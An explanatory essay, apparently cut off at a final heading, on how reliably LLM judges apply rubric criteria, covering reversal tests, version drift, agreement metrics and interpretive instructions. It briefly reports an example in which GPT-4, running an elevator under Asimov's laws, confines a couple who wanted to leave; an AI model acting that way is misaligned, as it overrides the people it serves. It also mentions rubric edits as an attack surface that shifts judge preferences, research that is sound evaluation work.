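In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge fails to reverse its verdict when the criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench, with answers from a Gemma model and a Llama model, and had another model, Mistral-7B, reverse the criterion while the conversation and answer stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

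A second test kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge should have given the two answers different verdicts, but it did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

A judge that tossed a fair coin would have changed its verdict half the time, so guessing doesn't explain such low rates. The judge more likely had a usual verdict that it gave whatever the criterion required. In line with this, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. That result is weaker evidence than the reversals, though, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

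The reversed criteria also have a weakness, because a judge can be right to keep its verdict. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend seeing a doctor today, and the reversed version requires it to recommend waiting a week. An answer that recommends neither fails both. The verdict has to change only if the second criterion is the exact negation of the first. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand, some errors may remain. The test with reversed answers avoids this problem, although the small model may not always have written the answer it was supposed to.

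The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so these rates may not be typical of current judges. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a current model. The nearest substitute is another experiment by Weng and colleagues, who replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Across their five judges, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. Current judges clearly respond to what a policy means, but this test shows only that their verdicts moved in the right direction, and the same edit changed far more verdicts for some judges than for others.

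Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that the judges they tested follow the policy, but that some also react to its layout. The largest effect of a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning was 10.4 percentage points, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to such rewrites as to meaningful changes.

Current judges can still treat a higher number as better when the rubric defines it as worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", without changing the criteria. A judge that followed the definitions should have given the same ratings as before once the scores were converted back. On a set of news summaries, the reversal reduced GPT-4o-mini's agreement with its earlier ratings by 24.9 percentage points more than repeating the original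 test did. For GPT-5.4 the figure was only 4.2 points. On a ten-point scale for chat answers, however, it was 15.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Gemma 4 31B. An operator can avoid this risk by using the highest number, rather than 1, for the best reply.

Operators can miss the effect of a new criterion if they look only at total scores. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, first using the usual criteria and then using a set that put accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, but the total moved by less than half a point out of 100 because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

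The 26.9% figure alone overstates the effect of the new criteria. Simply repeating the runs changed about 20% of outcomes, so the new criteria accounted for roughly 7 percentage points. An effect that small may be reasonable, since the more accurate answer is often also the better one by the old criteria.

Changing the form of the verdict had a larger effect than changing the criteria. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped a few related instructions, 41.6% of outcomes changed, mostly because the judge declared more ties. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. An operator who shortens the judge's output to save money may therefore change the effective objective more than one who rewrites the criteria.

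### Same words, different judge

Replacing the judge can change the verdicts even when the wording stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave machine-learning research proposals to the old and new versions of three open models, using the same prompt. They checked which proposals each version placed in the top 30%.

| Replacement | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over repeats of the same version |
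|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points |

Each of the three replacements departed from the old scores in a different way. The new Qwen gave higher scores to proposals of every quality. The new Gemma gave lower scores to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount could not restore the old scores. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments about each one. Rephrasing the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores but had no effect on the old version. A wording that works with one version may therefore fail with the next.

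Newer judges aren't reliably stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool, but two of the three open models became more lenient on average.

Changing the judge model can also change many verdicts while the total stays nearly the same. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as in a repeat run. The two models also had different settings, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Changing the judge can sometimes change the ranking as well. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 came first overall when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 judged the same responses by the same rubrics.

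If scores drop after an update, the cause may be the system that writes the replies. *Who Drifted* (2026) treats a new judge version and a harsher scoring prompt as two other possible causes. Rescoring a fixed set of old replies helps to distinguish these two from a change in the system, because any change in the old replies' scores must come from the judge or its prompt.

Zhang and Yang suggest running such a check before switching judges, using about 200 calls on examples from the operator's own field. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the operator should not use it. If it reorders the examples more than a repeat run would, the operator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If it is only consistently stricter or more lenient, adjusting the scores may be enough. They chose the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, and have since tried them on only two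 more pairs of models.

### A test procedure

The support-desk operator can test for both faults with a few hundred pairs of real replies. In every comparison, the operator should use the same replies, judge and settings, and show the judge each pair in both orders.

The operator first sends every prompt again unchanged. If the judge changes its verdict on 16 of 200 pairs, the noise baseline is 8%. If it were much higher, the operator would need to average several runs before testing anything else. Most of the changes will come from close pairs. In Yorke's repeats, about 43% of tied prompts changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

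The operator should next write several paraphrases, including one that moves a clause and one that uses a synonym, and ask someone else whether each keeps the meaning. "Choose whichever reply is more concise" probably does, but "Choose the shorter reply" doesn't, because it replaces the ambiguous "concise" with the wrong one of its meanings. If a paraphrase changes 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15%, subtracting the 8% due to noise leaves an effect of 7 percentage points. With only 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the operator has evidence of an effect but little idea of its size.

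For the reversals, the operator changes "more concise" to "less concise", and nearly every verdict that isn't a tie should switch to the other reply. A pass-or-fail criterion needs an exact negation, such as "omits at least one needed step" for "includes every needed step". Asking for the worse reply is unusual and might confuse a judge, so the operator can also try a realistic change, such as a stricter length limit. The operator should also remove a needed step from the winning reply. If this changes the verdict but reversing the criterion doesn't, the judge is probably applying its own standard for a good reply. If neither changes the verdict, the judge may be unable to detect the feature.

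| Identical repeats | Paraphrases | Reversals | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts stay | Verdicts stay | Verdicts switch | The judge follows the criterion, and small edits are fairly safe |
| Verdicts stay | Verdicts change | Verdicts switch | The judge follows the criterion but also reacts to the phrasing |
| Verdicts stay | Verdicts stay | Verdicts stay | The judge is ignoring the criterion |
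| Verdicts change often | Any result | Any result | Noise hides the answer, and the operator needs more runs |

Finally, the operator should repeat the comparison on pairs from the support desk that nobody looked at while choosing the wording, including some in which the shorter reply leaves out a step. They should compare the verdicts pair by pair, not just count how often each kind of reply wins. A public benchmark is no substitute for these pairs, because Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits which pass a benchmark can still shift a judge's preferences elsewhere, and that the shift can carry over into models trained on the judge's verdicts.

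A judge with the first pattern in the table may still read "concise" as "short". It would pick the truncated reply under every paraphrase and switch to the full one when asked for the less concise reply. These tests show whether the judge reads the criterion consistently, but a consistent reading may still differ from what the operator meant.

The operator needs to rerun the rewording tests after changing the judge model, the output format or the software around the judge. Locking the rubric into a fixed specification, as the RULERS method does, prevents accidental edits to the wording, but a new judge may still read it differently.

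## Measuring the judge against the author's own verdicts

A judge that passes every rewording test may still apply a standard the criterion's author never meant. To check, the author has to grade a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two. Grading takes hours, so operators often use a quicker check, such as whether several judges agree or whether the judge matches labels that other people have already supplied. A judge can do well on either check and still misread the author.

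### Agreement among judges

Rao and Callison-Burch took nine panels, or samples of graded texts, from seven public benchmarks, giving 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. Three of their judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The fourth, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Two panels had only yes-or-no criteria. The other seven used ordered scales, and on these, as mentioned earlier, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The table gives the figures for each, and the raters' agreement with one another. As before, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

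| Texts graded | Judges with one another | Judges with the human label | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
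| Chat replies, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The gap doesn't prove that the judges misread the criteria. On four of the six panels with a figure for agreement between raters, the judges matched the label better than the raters matched one another. Noisy labels would produce this pattern even if every judge read the criteria correctly.

The judges' shared errors are harder to attribute to noise. From each ordered-scale panel, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident verdicts in which Jev contradicted the label, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated it in about half. But on the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts the raters had disagreed about, so a rater may have shared Jev's reading in some of these cases.

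The judges' median verdict was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge's, even when the researchers switched to each company's more expensive model. A support-desk operator who adds two more judges may only get more verdicts based on the same reading of the criterion as "short".

### Conventions the text never stated

The learner essays, which trained raters had scored on six traits, give the clearest example of the unwritten conventions that Rao and Callison-Burch suspect. The grammar scale runs from errors "throughout" to "many", "some", "minimal" and finally "few or no", but it doesn't specify how many errors count as "some" in an essay by an English learner in grades 8 to 12. The raters could have learned that in training, but the judges had only the scale's wording and a note that the top level means native-like facility. The judges matched the labeled grammar level on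 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, while the two raters matched each other on 50.4%.

The cohesion scale describes features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. On this scale, the judges matched the label on 35.8% to 44.6% of essays, close to the raters' 45.3%. They still graded about half a level too low, and the two traits differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

On the essays as a whole, 99.5% of Jev's incorrect scores were too low. Raising all its scores by one level increased its exact matches from 13.4% to 50.4%. Jev ranked the essays about as well as one rater would, but its scores were generally too low.

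The assistant replies show a similar contrast. The judges agreed well with the labels for verbosity (0.58 to 0.69), which the text described as the amount of detail relative to the request. No judge scored above 0.33 on the other three criteria, which included correctness. The correctness labels had a 0.94 correlation with the same replies' overall helpfulness scores, so the raters may have been recording a general impression. The support-desk operator can probably trust a judge to notice how much a reply contains, but not whether the content is right.

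In another case, the judges applied an identical criterion for "engaging" to two sets of chat replies. They graded 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters on PersonaChat, and at most 0.31 below on Topical-Chat. The raters may have been comparing each reply with the others in its collection, which the judges couldn't do because they saw one reply at a time. But the two collections also differ in content and in how their creators assigned raters.

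Some of these conventions would surprise the criterion's author. One criterion asked whether a chat reply made good use of a supplied fact. Eighteen replies had no fact to use. The raters passed all 18, and Jev failed 16.

Others look like mistakes by the raters. Two of the three gave top marks for factual accuracy to an answer stating that an SD card needs no power supply, while every judge rated it only partially accurate. Adjusting a judge to match these labels would make the judge worse.

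Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test them by changing the text. They could not exclude the possibility that the judges all read criteria too literally, share habits from their training, or avoid giving top marks. The raters may also have disagreed on some texts. Label noise alone can't explain the errors on the essays, because it would have scattered them in both directions.

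One result also counts against the idea that the text lacked something essential. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, read the same essay descriptions, without examples, and matched the labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why Decider did so much better than the others. They propose rerunning the essays with a sample essay for each level, or giving the judges' text to untrained people. If those people also graded too low, the wording would be the likely cause.

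### Agreement with other people

Human labels are a better check than a second judge, but the result can depend heavily on whose labels are used. In the MultiPref experiment by Pan and colleagues, a fixed rule contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of comparisons when it used that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' scores.

Averaging might have caused the jump by combining distinct opinions into one that nobody held. To check, Pan and colleagues instead used the scores of a single other rater in 2,175 comparisons. Disagreement still rose by 29.4 percentage points. Across all eligible comparisons, raters' own scores predicted their preferences better than their peers' average scores did for 73 of 80 raters, and equally well for the other seven.

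The 0.6% probably makes the raters' own scores look more predictive than they are, since people who have just called one response more helpful and more truthful are unlikely to prefer the other. The 28.8% is more useful to an operator. Under this rule, a judge that perfectly reproduced the average rater's criterion scores would still contradict a given rater's choice in more than a quarter of these comparisons. The experiment shows that an author who wants a judge to apply the author's own standard can't check it against someone else's labels, though it doesn't show which rater was right.

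### Counting the errors

Suppose the support-desk operator grades 200 replies on whether each contains everything the customer needs. The operator passes 160 and fails 40. The judge passes the same 160 and 20 that the operator failed, so the two agree on 180 replies, or 90%.

Most of that agreement would occur by chance, because both of them pass most replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

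The operator passes 80% of replies and the judge passes 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a reply 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so chance agreement is 74%. Their observed agreement is 90%, which gives κ = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.62.

The judge passes 20 of the 40 replies that the operator would fail, yet many people would accept its 90% agreement and kappa of 0.62. If those 20 are the ones with a missing step, the judge has missed half of what the operator wrote the criterion to catch.

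Medical benchmarks often report macro-F1, which combines a score for each verdict:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For "pass", TP is the number of replies that both the judge and the operator pass, FP the number that only the judge passes, and FN the number that only the operator passes. Here F1 is 320/340 = 0.94 for "pass" and 40/60 = 0.67 for "fail", and macro-F1 is their average, 0.80. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 because it gives both verdicts equal weight even when one is much rarer.

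The next table compares this judge with two others on the same 200 replies.

| What the judge does | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Bad replies passed | Good replies failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every good reply and 20 bad ones | 90% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 50% | 0% |
| Fails every bad reply and 20 good ones | 90% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Passes everything | 80% | 0 | 0.44 | 100% | 0% |

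The two judges with 90% agreement make opposite mistakes, and only the last two columns show which. Agreement also depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If the operator failed half the replies instead of a fifth, a judge that still passed every good reply and half the bad ones would agree with the operator only 75% of the time, although its reading of the criterion hadn't changed.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same lopsided errors in a real judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which items each contained. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can use a per-item breakdown to decide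 which criteria to rewrite first.

Zhu also tested statistics that need no human verdicts, including KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so an error-free judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations at the same error rate, changing only the set of answers moved KR-20 from about 0.01 to 0.68. To evaluate the judge, an operator needs correct verdicts for comparison or has to vary the judge's instructions.

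In a sample of 200 replies, only the 40 bad ones show how often the judge passes bad replies, so the 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points takes nearly 100 bad replies. If only one ordinary reply in a hundred is bad, the operator should add replies that are likely to fail, such as ones with a step removed. The judge's overall agreement with the author will then differ from its agreement on ordinary traffic, but the share of bad replies it passes will still be representative if the added failures resemble real ones.

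Some of the operator's verdicts may also be out of date because of criteria drift. If the operator would now grade a reply differently, the judge's disagreement with the old verdict is little evidence that it misread the criterion.

### How much agreement to expect

HealthBench lets us compare the judge's agreement with physicians to physicians' agreement with one another. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the benchmark's GPT-4.1 grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when judging whether replies met its criteria. Macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. So the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

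The physicians disagreed in about 22.5% of cases. The paper argues that this limits any grader's score, and it does, because no verdict can match two physicians who contradict each other. Clearer criteria might not raise that limit much. Differences in rubric design explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Neither specialty nor the other recorded features explained the 81.8% that was specific to individual cases. But the average mostly reflects easy cases, and the paper leaves open how well graders do where physicians disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that HealthBench refined its criteria for its grader, so graders may do worse on a new criterion.

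*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench for Japan, checked newer graders against HealthBench's physicians on 52 overlapping cases. The graders fell modestly short, scoring 0.667 to 0.674 compared with 0.728 among the physicians. In the paper's own review, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criterion verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. Their disagreements added up over a rubric, so their total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

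*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) set a pass mark for its judge based on physicians' scores. Three senior physicians graded the same 159 responses as the judge, without seeing its verdicts or one another's. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and asked a fourth to decide where those two disagreed. The judge passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too lenient, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes the judge more likely to pass.

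None of the three physicians had helped write the rubrics. This kept the check independent, but it also meant the check measured whether the judge reads the criteria as other doctors do. A judge could meet this standard and still miss what a criterion's author, such as a hospital's clinical lead, meant. The operator can adapt the method by asking a colleague to grade the sample too. If the colleague agrees with the operator's grades no more often than the judge does, the wording is probably too ambiguous for any reader.

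### Replies with more than one right verdict

Some disagreements have no single correct answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing raters to pick one verdict in such cases can make the wrong judge look best.

Suppose the operator grades 100 replies. Sixty are clearly complete and 20 are clearly incomplete. The other 20 leave out a step that most phones perform automatically. The operator would accept either verdict on these but passes them when forced to choose. Judge A gets the 80 clear replies right and fails the 20 borderline ones. Judge B passes the borderline replies but also passes 10 of the clearly incomplete ones.

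| How the operator records verdicts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per reply | 80% | 90% |
| Every verdict the operator would accept | 100% | 90% |

If the operator gave only one verdict per reply, they would choose judge B, even though it is the only judge that made a real mistake. Alternatively, the rater can tick every option that seems reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. For the borderline replies, the operator would tick both "pass" and "fail".

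An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that a rater's answer to a forced-choice question depends on how the rater interprets the question, on lapses of attention, and on which option the rater picks when several seem acceptable. People and models can have different habits in picking among acceptable options. The usual agreement score counts this difference as an error by the judge, even if both would have ticked the same options when allowed to tick more than one. For yes-or-no questions, the earlier version suggests an easy remedy of adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

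Someone then has to decide how to handle borderline cases. A moderation team might remove a comment if at least half its raters include "toxic" among their reasonable answers, or it might use a lower cutoff. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy choice, which a judge's agreement score can't determine.

In a comparison of nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. That figure is the worst case, so the loss in a typical project may be much smaller. Operators who rarely find two verdicts acceptable for the same item will lose little by using the standard method.

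Response sets also won't resolve a dispute between people who are each certain. The strict Thai bar examiner would presumably have ticked only low scores, and the two lenient examiners only high ones. The sets would record their disagreement accurately, but someone would still have to choose whose standard the judge should follow.

### When newer models do no better

A judge that misreads a criterion today may not improve with the next model. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found little sign of such improvement for one difficult criterion, the quality of AI safety research proposals. Nobody can look up the right answer for this criterion, so their benchmark scores models on whether they prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers.

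Ten researchers graded 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They graded alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. At first, other researchers shared a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They shared 68% of the preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals in which that researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

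The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The other 18, released between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, all scored within the range that guessing could produce, including the most recent. With 92 pairs, that range extends about ten points either side of 50%, so the benchmark could miss a small improvement but would have shown a large one. These were the pairs a researcher had felt most certain about.

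The models' explanations suggest that the models read the rubric differently than its author intended. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the rubric given to both graders and models said not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still appeared to rely on that question. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though only 18 pairs shared a question.

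A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. They might have different preferences after a week's thought, so a model that disagrees with a ten-minute verdict isn't necessarily wrong.

Where results are available, they provide a separate check on both the operator's verdicts and the judge's. The support desk can count how many customers managed to sign in after each kind of reply.

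## Rewriting the criterion and telling the judge how to read it

Suppose the support-desk operator finds that the judge passes half of the replies that are missing a step. Before replacing the judge, the operator can change its prompt.

| Repair | Support-desk version | What it can fix | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower wording | "Includes every step needed to sign in" | A word with several meanings | Cases the author did not foresee |
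| Worked examples | Four graded replies in the prompt | An unclear boundary | The judge may copy incidental features of the examples |
| An interpretive instruction | "Apply this rule in light of its purpose" | Judges taking different approaches to the same text | Verdicts that were right before |
| A locked specification | A fixed checklist, with a quotation to support each verdict | An interpretation that shifts from reply to reply | The chance to correct a bad interpretation along the way |
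| A rubric derived from labelled cases | Criteria a model writes after seeing the judge's errors | Failures the author had not put into words | Hours of grading, and some fit to cases outside the sample |

### Treating criteria like statutes

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested both narrower wording and interpretive instructions. They started from constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses against written principles and developers train another model on those judgments. In their analogy, writing the principles is legislation, applying them is adjudication, and updating the model is enforcement. Statutes can be as vague as principles, but legislatures and agencies can amend them, and courts have precedents and established rules of interpretation, while a model applying a constitution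 usually has no such process for amendment or rules to guide its reading.

Their opening example puts GPT-4 in charge of an elevator under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Because a deadly virus was spreading outside, GPT-4 confined a couple who wanted to reach the lobby. The laws don't specify whether confinement counts as harm.

He and colleagues measured how far reasonable readers of a rule disagree. If a share p of the readers find that a response complies, the disagreement is

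D = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

D is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 readers, D is 0.41 if one dissents and 0.92 if four do. The rules were 56 principles reworded from Anthropic's published constitution, and the main test set was 5,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection.

The first experiment used five open-weight models as readers. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. He and his colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and tried 12 instructions for interpreting them, giving every model the same instruction each time. They adapted the instructions from *Reading Law*, a book on legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. "Narrow" tells the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. "Broad" tells it to ask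 what a reasonable designer wanted the rule to achieve. "Omitted case" tells it to treat anything the rule doesn't address as outside the rule's scope, and "surplus meaning" tells it to assume that every word adds something.

Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, so giving them a shared one usually helped. The best instruction depended on the rule, so an operator can't use the same one for every criterion. Most instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit, only the "surplus meaning" instruction removed more disagreement from disputed cases, on average, than it added to cases where the models had agreed.

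In the second experiment, a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, followed each of the 12 instructions in turn to simulate 12 readers. A smaller model, the refiner, then revised the five rules on which those readings differed most. In one version, the refiner was given three disputed conversations and wrote ten revisions. The program kept the revision with the least disagreement on a development set and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement fell below 0.01. In the other version, He and colleagues trained the refiner with a reward weighted 80% for agreement and 20% for staying close to the original text. Seven people then assessed whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning.

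The table shows the revisions that He and colleagues selected for low disagreement and little change in meaning, with the average disagreement on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
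| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

### Agreement on the wrong reading

The original torture rule was "Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment." Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with these. A cake recipe does not oppose torture, so a literal reader might fail it, but a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. The revised rule only bans promoting or condoning such treatment, so the recipe passes on either reading. This probably explains much of the drop in disagreement.

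But the two rules differ when a user praises torture and the model replies with a neutral history of the subject. The original seems to require an objection, and the revision doesn't. He and colleagues acknowledge that having to denounce something is different from not endorsing it, but most of their annotators thought the revision kept the rule's meaning. Three of the five revisions turn a duty into a ban in this way. This improves the rule if its author only wanted the ban, but otherwise it removes a requirement the author intended.

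The loop that relied on prompting alone departed further from the original rule, turning "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every response include an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, but it is hard to imagine that the original rule's author wanted one. He and colleagues attribute such revisions to the refiner fitting the particular conversations it saw. The prompt-based revisions failed the human check, and the paper concludes that a person should review the final wording. It also warns that consistent judgments may still depart from the rulemaker's intent.

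The disagreement score can't detect this problem, because D is 0 whether all 12 readers pass a reply or all 12 fail it. The support-desk operator could bring disagreement close to zero by replacing "prefer the more concise reply" with "prefer the reply with fewer words", but the truncated reply would then win every time. The operator should adopt a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to the operator's own grades. Disagreement between readings is still useful for finding criteria that need attention, since measuring it requires no grading.

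The 12 readers were also a single model given different prompts, and the refiner had optimized its revisions for that same model. Readers based on another model might still interpret the new wording differently from one another.

### Text or purpose

The operator might write "at most 40 words" so that customers can act quickly. A 43-word reply that needs every word breaks the text of that rule but serves its purpose. The judge's verdict depends on whether it follows the text or the purpose.

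Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with cases in which a rule's text and its purpose point to different verdicts. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule without defeating its purpose, while a customer's naughty monkey does the opposite. In five experiments, they gave such cases to 13 models and compared the answers with people's.

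Both text and purpose affected every model's verdicts, and text usually had the larger effect. In an experiment with four fairly recent small models, the estimated effect of violating the text ranged from 1.75 to 2.72 across conditions, and the effect of defeating the purpose ranged from 0.8 to 1.19. The models' average ratings for each type of case correlated closely with the human averages, with a median correlation of 0.91. In another experiment, raising the reasoning effort made no detectable difference for most models, although it led Claude Sonnet 5 to give the text somewhat less weight.

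The prompts in the restaurant example told the models why the ban existed. The results show that models take a stated purpose into account, but not that they would infer the purpose from the words "no dogs" alone. An operator who writes only "at most 40 words" is relying on the judge to guess the reason for the limit.

In conversations where the "narrow" and "broad" instructions gave opposite verdicts, He and colleagues found that all five of their models leaned towards the broad reading by default. The lean varied by rule, though, and most of the models read a rule about avoiding toxicity and racism narrowly. Leaving out an interpretive instruction therefore doesn't make a judge neutral. Nunes and colleagues found greater weight on text, perhaps because a ban on dogs has a much clearer literal meaning than a duty to minimize threats to humanity.

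An instruction may also fail to change how a model decides. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, the opposite of the pattern among professional judges. Several attempts to prompt the model to decide more like them failed. Sympathy for a defendant differs from the purpose of a rule, so the result is only a warning that explaining a criterion's purpose to a model may not work either.

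*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for how models interpret text. The researchers invented 138 insurance disputes that depend on the ordinary meaning of a word. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and the dispute is over whether that includes a satellite navigation system damaged in an accident. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings. Some asked whether the customer was covered, others whether the customer was not covered, and others whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage. A model gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

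Much of this came from weak models and awkward questions. The set included GPT-2 and several models not trained to follow instructions, and one phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. GPT-4's nine verdicts were unanimous on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but at least seven of them agreed on 125. GPT-4 also matched people's answers best. With the plainest phrasing, its answers explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered. Even with the cut-off between "yes" and "no" fitted to the human answers, though, it contradicted the majority's answer in about one dispute in six.

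Commercial models can be inconsistent too. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes work by Carissa Chen, who asked 16 of them 100 historical questions of textual interpretation, using more than 800,000 queries. Chen found that the answers changed over time, so the same product might answer the same question differently a few months later.

These findings are compatible with the restaurant experiments. Nunes and colleagues averaged many ratings of cases designed to separate text from purpose, whereas Purushothama and colleagues counted single verdicts on disputes where ordinary people often disagreed. A model can respond sensibly to text and purpose on average and still be unreliable on a close case. The operator receives single verdicts, and a criterion is supposed to settle close cases.

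The support desk can run its own version of the restaurant test using the 43-word reply and a 25-word reply that meets the word limit but defeats its purpose by leaving out a step. The operator should have the judge assess both replies with and without a sentence stating the purpose, such as "The limit exists so that customers can finish the task quickly." If the sentence doesn't change either verdict, the judge is probably applying the word limit literally, and the operator needs a separate criterion for missing steps.

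### Examples and rubrics derived from labelled cases

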